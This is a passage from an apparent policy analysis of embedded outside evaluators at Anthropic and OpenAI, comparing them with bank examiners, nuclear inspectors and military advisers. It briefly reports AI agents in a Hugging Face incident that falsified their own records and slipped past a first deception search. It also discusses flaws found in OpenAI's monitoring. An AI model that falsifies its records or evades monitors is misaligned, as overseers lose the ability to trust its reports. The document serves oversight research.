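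METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. One input was an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

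METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). On that estimate, if the company's pace had doubled, it would still be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

In informal Slack polls, employees gave much higher figures, estimating that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. If AI made half the work in a project twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take about 54 per cent of the original time, making it 1.85 times as fast. Both the employees and METR could therefore be roughly right. An evaluator who had only talked to staff might have got a very misleading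 figure.

Access to unreleased models made the largest difference. Anthropic's published estimate, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which is good evidence that deep access taught them something. METR could not have published the finding in this form under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, which exclude results on internal-only models.

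METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

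KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public sentence was accurate on Anthropic's central estimate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial beside the uncertainty. But only someone who had read both versions could point out that public readers couldn't tell how close to two the company thought it was, or how unsure it was.

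### What Anthropic redacted

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred, and it included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

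The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it wrote that its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so other experts can't help with the question on which METR most needed a second opinion.

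McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a road map for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. This is a strong argument for hiding research methods. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides which details would help other developers go faster, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material would have done so.

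The embedded team's terms should be better because Anthropic can no longer redact everything non-public, but how much better depends on what it can still redact. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, which would leave most of the evidence on acceleration publishable. However, Anthropic's announcement also describes training and computing information as commercially sensitive. If the embedded team publishes a report on the same subject, comparing it with the November report would show whether the new terms have changed much.

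METR published its report at a delicate time for Anthropic, which planned to sell shares to the public later that month. The report also embarrassed Amodei, who had called for slower progress while METR was measuring an acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR was willing to embarrass the company, as it had been in its May review. But investors may welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast, and McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own.

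### Six people, chosen by the company

Global Security Mag collected reactions to Anthropic's scheme from computer security professionals. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He wrote that the team would receive as many documents as employees do and would spend most of its time keeping up, while also designing its own tests.

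He has a point about the comparison with banks. Six is close to the seven posts the FDIC had for Signature Bank in 2022, and far below the 20 the Federal Reserve planned for Silicon Valley Bank. Both banks were much smaller than the giants in Anthropic's comparison. The team can hand some of its reading to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but it also has to check for the agents' mistakes. Anthropic's other evaluators could share the work, but they have less access, and those in the first tier can publish only with Anthropic's approval.

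Gyges challenges METR's independence more broadly. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the firm being audited. Anthropic's test of independence covers shares in the company and financial or operational dependence, but not the social ties that METR discloses.

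This criticism seems fair, although METR's publications suggest that its ties haven't silenced it. Advisers in Vietnam and new bank examiners arrived as strangers and had to build rapport, whereas some embedded METR staff may know people at the company before their first day. Those ties may help them hear about problems sooner, but they also mean that replacing one METR evaluator with another would do little to restore distance from the company.

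Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR's finding that the pace had doubled, for example, didn't oblige the company to do anything. The September pledge makes it more embarrassing to end the arrangement, but the company could still narrow it gradually.

Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which concerns experts, according to Reuters. OpenAI also approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether a rejection for security reasons was really about security. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers only computing costs, devices and workspace. Goodfire has a closer commercial tie to OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire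 for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

### OpenAI's answer to its critics

The main complaint about OpenAI's programme is its narrow scope. Amodei had described evaluators who would check whether a company keeps to its own safety practices, but thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI does this. The assessors will study a training run, a set of tests and the behaviour of particular models. Even if they do this well, they could miss managers ignoring a safety rule unless the breach happened to show up in the records.

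OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, told NPR that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most important for testing key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

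Starting with a pilot is reasonable, and a short stay can suit a well-defined question, as the three-week tests of monitoring systems showed. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because OpenAI could have copied the proposal METR had published a month earlier or the broader terms Anthropic had already announced.

Transluce expects broader and deeper access from OpenAI in early 2027, although the details are not final. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system, broader than the one in the summer, but have not yet settled its scope.

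## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI companies

The evaluators who moved into Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn have been there for weeks at most. It is too early to tell whether long stays will make them better informed or more lenient, so the older cases have to serve as the guide.

| Case | Tenure | Turnover | On the premises | Legal power | Who chose the evaluators | Step that mainly failed |
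|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers in Vietnam | 6 to 12 months | Very high | Yes, in the field | None over the host unit | US military | Reporting and relay |
| Advisers in Iraq and Afghanistan | About 9 months | Very high | Yes, until the withdrawal from small units | None over the host unit | US military | Reporting, later disclosure too |
| Inspectors at Davis-Besse | At least 17 months (senior resident) | One of two posts empty for a year | Yes | Yes | NRC | Recognition |
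| New York Fed at Goldman Sachs | Up to 5 years by rule | Unclear | Yes | Yes | New York Fed | Reporting |
| New York Fed at JPMorgan | Under a year when the trades grew | Nearly the whole team in 2011 | Yes | Yes | New York Fed | Recognition, or by one account reporting |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Under 2 years | Whole team in 2021 | Unclear | Yes | San Francisco Fed | Reporting and relay |
| Signature Bank | Under 2 years on average | A post empty 60% of the time | Not from 2020 to 2022 | Yes | FDIC | Reporting |
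| Short visits to AI companies | 2 days to 3 weeks | Not applicable | Mostly | None | The company | Relay to the public |
| Teams inside AI companies | 6 weeks to open-ended | Too early to tell | Yes | None | The company | Too early to tell |

In five of the seven older cases, evaluators mostly understood what was wrong, but their findings then stalled inside their own organisations. Advisers toned down their reports, generals disputed them, and bank supervisors waited for more evidence or for one another. Disclosure clearly failed only in Afghanistan, after the coalition had pulled its advisers out of the battalions. Evaluators who work on the premises seem to find out about large problems.

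That pattern may partly reflect how the cases came to light. Investigators can find an ignored condition report in a file, but not a doubt that an engineer never voiced, so failures of disclosure are probably more common than the table shows.

The other columns support weaker conclusions. High turnover appears in most rows, but every older row is a failure, with no settled team under similar pressure for comparison. Reporting failed among advisers who stayed nine months and among New York Fed examiners who could stay five years, so tenure alone doesn't predict which step will fail. Legal power got inspectors and examiners the facts but didn't make their agencies act on them. Companies chose their own evaluators only in the last two rows, so the older cases can't show what difference that makes. The closest evidence is that factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory or its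 agents paid for the audit.

### Access by consent

Military advisers worked under conditions most like those of AI evaluators, since they had no authority over their hosts and needed their goodwill. They learned a great deal but did not report all of it. The pressure to leave things out is stronger at AI companies, which can end an evaluation as well as ignore it. METR has already described unflattering claims that it left out of its pilot with four companies, much as advisers left things out of their reports. The comparison is too harsh on METR in one respect, because advisers also softened their reports to please their own army, and nothing suggests that METR's donors want good news about AI companies.

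September's White House accord changed little here. It is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Campaign groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published, that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

AI developers will soon face firmer auditing duties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) explains that from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries.

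A company required to hire an auditor may still choose which one. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes this conflict of interest and proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. California has taken a smaller step with a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). All three would reduce evaluators' need to please the company, but none would have helped at Davis-Besse, where the company neither chose nor paid the inspectors.

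### Short stays in companies that change quickly

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) classifies outside evaluations partly by duration, and its longest category covers anything over 20 business days, or about a month. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fall in the longest category, but inspectors need one to two years to learn a nuclear plant.

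The risk of evaluators growing lenient over many years therefore matters less for now, although the New York Fed supervisor saw capture set in within three weeks. The risk that newcomers miss things matters more, at least for broad questions such as whether managers follow the company's safety rules. It matters less for narrow technical questions, since newcomers found flaws in two companies' monitoring in three weeks.

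AI companies also change faster than plants or banks, and some simple arithmetic shows why that affects the best length of stay. Suppose that each month an evaluator learns a fifth of what they don't yet know about a company, while a share d of what they do know goes out of date. If K is the share they know now, next month's share is

K + 0.2(1 − K) − dK,

and over time K settles at 0.2/(0.2 + d). These numbers are invented, but the comparison between slow and fast change is useful.

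| | Slow change (d = 0.01) | Fast change (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most the evaluator can ever know | 95% | 67% |
| Months to get within a tenth of that | 10 | 7 |
| Share of old knowledge still valid after a year away | 89% | 28% |

Where things change quickly, an evaluator's knowledge stops growing sooner and at a lower point, so a third or fourth year on site adds little to offset the risk of familiarity. But that knowledge also goes out of date much faster while the evaluator is away. The FDA could send an investigator back to a device plant after a colleague's visit and expect most of what the investigator knew to still be valid, whereas an AI company would have to bring its evaluator back within months for the same to be true.

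Some of a company's practices change more slowly than its code. A manager's habit of waiving tests before a launch may outlast several generations of models, and an evaluator who stays two years is more likely to recognise it. Fast change therefore weakens the case for long stays much more for evaluators studying a model than for those studying how the company makes decisions.

### A small profession

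According to Fortune (2026), most expertise in the safety of the most advanced models is still inside the companies that build them. Some evaluators therefore come from these companies. Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long regarded advanced AI as a grave danger.

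The older warning about capture applies more strongly when evaluators already know the company's staff, since the Dutch survey of financial supervisors traced part of the problem to earlier careers in the industry. Rotation is also a weaker remedy in that case. Moving an examiner from Goldman to another bank at least changes the staff they deal with, but a replacement AI evaluator may know the same people as the last one.

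However, shared background doesn't necessarily make evaluators sympathetic to a company's managers. Evaluators' friends are more likely to be on the company's safety staff, who sometimes disagree with the managers. Critics of effective altruism also mostly worry that evaluators exaggerate the danger. An evaluator might be blunt about a chief executive's haste but gentle about a monitoring system that a friend built. Much of the work now under way at OpenAI assesses systems and tests of this kind. So far there is little sign of such gentleness, as METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

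### Records that don't depend on candour

An AI evaluator can give a model the same task a hundred times, whereas a bank examiner can't rerun a trader's decision. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send it questions and read the answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also see some of its internal workings, such as the activity of its artificial neurons. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of them and train the model further. Evaluators can gather evidence at each level even if employees won't talk to them.

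Companies also record what their AI agents do and often how they reason as they work, whereas an engineer who doubts a valve test may never write the doubt down. Evaluators can use these records without earning anyone's trust, so they have less need for rapport, which was the main reason to accept long stays and friendly relations.

Records also make it easier to catch a lenient evaluator. As Charnock and colleagues describe, if a company keeps an old model available after replacing it, a second evaluator can repeat the first one's tests and compare the results. No bank or nuclear agency could repeat an inspection under identical conditions. AI companies don't always allow repeat tests, and OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before the investigators arrived.

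Evaluators can keep their own questions secret too. In a pilot that MINT Research describes, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so its staff could not prepare for them. The NRC has a similar aim when it tells inspectors at fuel plants to vary their night and weekend hours.

The reply to this argument is that staff tell evaluators where to look. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR, explaining why assessors at OpenAI should be able to interview employees. Suppose five of 100,000 transcripts reveal a problem and an evaluator has time to read 200 closely. If she picks them at random, she has about a 1 per cent chance of reading at least one of the five. If an engineer mentions that the problem is in one training run, whose 500 transcripts include all five, her chance rises to about 92 per cent.

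An AI reader could search all 100,000, but someone still has to tell it what to search for. The Hugging Face investigators' first search for deception missed the agents that had falsified their own records. Davis-Besse shows that having the records isn't always enough, since the resident inspectors had seen the important ones and didn't connect them. A remark from one of the plant's engineers that the rust must be coming from the vessel head might have helped them more than another hundred documents.

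Records from AI systems may also become harder to interpret. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. Some dangerous decisions also barely appear in records. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that many of the worst risks come from how a company sets up its training runs, which depends on people and institutions as much as on any one model. A log may show that someone turned off a check, but not that a manager had asked three times why the run was late.

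Records seem to reduce the need for rapport when an evaluator is checking a specific claim, but rapport still seems to matter for finding problems that nobody has yet thought of. An evaluator testing whether a monitor catches a certain kind of misbehaviour needs little rapport, while one asked whether anything is wrong needs a good deal. Records therefore weaken the older lesson about rapport but don't overturn it. With records, evaluators rely less on being told about problems and more on recognising them.

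The three main categories of access in the work by Charnock and colleagues are the model, information about it, and time. Oddly, access to staff is not one of them. An evaluator could reach the highest level on all three without speaking privately to any engineer.

### Handovers, terms and pairs

The cases give good reasons for an overlap between outgoing and incoming evaluators, which takes few resources. Advisers in Vietnam mostly had no overlap and repeated suggestions that had already failed. JPMorgan's new supervisors had six weeks and still had to start again with introductory meetings, so the overlap probably needs to be longer than that at a large company, though nobody has measured how long.

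The Silicon Valley Bank case complicates handovers, because the bank's new supervisors inherited a good rating and spent months gathering enough evidence to change it. A handover should pass on facts, contacts and unanswered questions, and the newcomer should reach their own judgement before reading the predecessor's. Departures should also be staggered. If METR's six people at Anthropic each served 18 months and left at even intervals, one would leave every three months and the other five could brief the replacement.

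The older cases don't show exactly how long an evaluator's term should be. The NRC has changed its limit repeatedly without testing any version of it. At an AI company, a term of about two years would give an evaluator time to learn the place and would end before the later years, when new knowledge adds least, but this is a guess.

A fixed term also helps protect an AI evaluator's access. An evaluator on a rolling arrangement can lose access by annoying the company, but a company that commits to two years gives up most of its power to punish an unwelcome report in the first year. The debate over nuclear inspectors had no reason to consider this benefit, because inspectors can't lose their right of access by annoying the plant. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are a defined period, but a team hoping for a second engagement still has a reason to be agreeable during the first.

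The quantitative evidence is strongest for using pairs of evaluators. At medical device plants, recalls were more likely when the same investigator kept returning, but less likely when a colleague had inspected in between. But the pair needs different vantage points. At Davis-Besse, both resident inspectors read the same condition report and missed its meaning. Two METR employees who share an office at Anthropic may not check each other much, and METR's other staff can't see their work. An evaluator from a second organisation, with the same access and a separate view of the evidence, would be a better check. Leicht also wants several capable organisations, so that the government doesn't have to rely on one never making a mistake.

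### Getting findings out

Most of the older failures came after someone had recognised the problem, and a separate reporting line addresses that stage. Vann's report on Ap Bac went up through the commanders who disagreed with it, and Signature's critical letter waited behind another document in the same office. Transluce's right to take its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board avoids this problem inside the company.

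Anthropic's draft federal bill would require registered outside evaluators to report any "imminent" risk of a listed kind to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would help in an emergency, but it would have done nothing about the rust at Davis-Besse or the liquidity faults at Silicon Valley Bank, which built up slowly and looked manageable until late. A better rule would also require regular reports, whether or not anything is urgent, so that an evaluator never has to decide alone when a concern has become urgent enough to report.

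Whoever receives the findings also has to be able to act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank's failure supports her point, because its supervisors had 31 open findings at the time.

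### Interviews and protection for staff

Private interviews are easy to arrange, and several older inquiries relied on them. Beim's group promised confidentiality, and GAO spoke to bank examiners individually. Neither inquiry compared what people said in private with what they said in front of a manager, so the benefit of privacy is plausible but unmeasured. Psychological research on how people pass on bad news also suggests that privacy helps.

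It is harder to keep a conversation with evaluators secret when managers can see who met them. Evaluators could address this by choosing interviewees at random. If they interview 40 of 400 engineers every quarter, an invitation reveals nothing about the person invited, and someone with a worry can raise it when their turn comes. The average wait would be two and a half years, though, so people would also need a way to approach evaluators directly. Apollo's terms at OpenAI make that difficult, because Apollo must involve the company when anyone outside the approved list contacts it.

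Protection against dismissal matters more after what happened at OpenAI in the autumn, whoever was right. A draft federal bill from June, the Great American AI Act, would have extended the strongest state protections for whistleblowers to the whole country, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The details of any such law will matter. Carmen Segarra's lawsuit failed because the guidance she accused Goldman of breaching was neither a law nor a regulation. Most of what AI companies promise about safety is in their own policies, so a law that protects people only when they report a crime would leave out an engineer who tells METR that her team skipped a test the company had promised to run.

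### Rotation between rivals

Moving evaluators from one AI company to another would limit how familiar they become with each company and let them compare companies. Comparison exposed the risk at Davis-Besse and drew attention to the losses at Silicon Valley Bank. But an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI may know a training method worth billions of dollars, whereas bank examiners who move from Goldman to Morgan Stanley know about a business that both banks already largely understand. Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several AI companies could unintentionally pass on such knowledge.

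Suggested safeguards from other industries include non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and escorts on site. These can keep files from leaving the building, but evaluators will still remember what they saw. Escorts also hinder private conversation, which is a serious drawback when the evaluator may already have seen the secrets being protected.

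Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined the security risks of outside access with 39 experts and support from Google. They identified seven kinds of risk: theft of a model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, ways round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that persists when it should have ended. They recommend limiting access in time and to what each evaluator needs to know. Both limits conflict with long embedded stays, in which evaluators explore widely because they don't know in advance what they will need. This conflict is manageable if the company renews broad access every few months and can't refuse renewal because of a finding.

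A gap between postings would ease the problem of evaluators remembering what they learned at the previous company. On the invented figures for fast change, only about 28 per cent of an evaluator's knowledge would still be valid after a year, so it would have lost most of its commercial value, but also much of its use for comparing the two companies. It may be better to keep each team at one company for its term and have a small separate group compare the teams' findings, with technical detail removed. METR's rules for its Anthropic team do not currently allow this, even though METR works with both companies.

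### Evaluators who never leave

Leicht wants a few people from outside organisations inside each leading company at all times. They would read its Slack, eat in its cafeteria, look through its logs, ask to talk to its executives and investigate incidents at the government's request. They would also have a direct line to government agencies. His main reason is that if companies use AI to build better AI, they may make the critical decisions long before a release, and a government that only hears about finished models will be too late. AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), similarly ranks continuous verification, designed to withstand deception, highest of its four levels of assurance and time-limited audits lowest.

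He prefers outside organisations to government staff because they have the expertise and already have rapport with the companies' safety teams. If staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) joined a Slack channel, he thinks "the channel would go quiet". Outside organisations also don't belong to any of the departments fighting over AI policy, so their knowledge would not be lost whichever one wins. And he finds it too intrusive for officials to sit inside private companies, as Chinese Communist Party officials do in much of China's industry.

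Leicht accepts that the same rapport makes evaluators less likely to confront their hosts, and he suggests rotating them and letting more organisations into the field. But he mainly argues that capture is a bigger problem as long as companies can refuse evaluation, and that a government mandate would let evaluators become more adversarial. The table only partly supports him. A mandate would remove the fear of losing access, which METR described as a pressure, but bank examiners had mandates and the New York Fed was still timid with Goldman.

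His arguments are also in tension. If employees go quiet around officials, they may also go quiet around a METR employee who phones those officials. The example of resident nuclear inspectors is somewhat reassuring, since they are government employees and plant workers do bring them allegations. Even so, evaluators would need to tell staff plainly what they pass on and to whom.

### Government evaluators

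The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described civil penalties and said that states could adopt stronger rules.

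*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal, models its federal examiners on bank and nuclear supervision and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in contractors' factories. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities but would deal only with national security. This limit would reassure companies, but it might exclude the question METR studied at Anthropic, how much AI is speeding up research, unless that counted as a security matter.

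Two rival bills would leave evaluation to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues say that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" in the legislative proposals he published on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

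Government evaluators would solve the problems of consent and choice, because the company couldn't send them home or choose friendlier ones. The older cases suggest that the weak points would then be inside the government, where there are already signs of trouble. The Commerce Department's centre for assessing advanced AI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

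That request makes the objection about state power concrete. Evaluators with access to every leading company would give a White House a detailed view of some of the country's most valuable firms, which it could use to favour one over another. The White House could also suppress an inconvenient finding, much as Harkins played down Ap Bac. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* includes a related objection, that a federal review with intelligence staff and industry influence would be no better than relying on company executives. Anthropic's draft bill addresses part of these concerns by letting only the Commerce Department act against a model, and only if it persuades a federal judge. But the need to persuade a judge would also protect Anthropic, and the bill would override some state laws.

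Security is a reason both for and against government review of models. Representative Josh Gottheimer holds that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would give the NSA 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release. But every additional person with access to a model's internals is another target for a foreign intelligence service, whoever employs them. The risk framework by Hurel and colleagues covers only private evaluators and independent researchers, so its controls would need reworking before they could apply to government officials.

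The best arrangement on the evidence would probably combine parts of both plans. A law would guarantee access, a public body would choose and pay the evaluators, and people from outside government would do most of the daily work. This is closer to the later stages of Leicht's plan than to the SAFE AI Act. It would remove the company's control without giving the White House its own staff inside each firm, although news could still get lost in passing through the public body.

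None of the bills will bring this about soon. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it became law in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, but without embedded evaluators the Secretary would depend on the companies and their chosen assessors to learn of an emergency. Leicht's plan could begin much sooner if, as he thinks, a White House request would be enough to make companies comply, though a later request could end it just as quickly.
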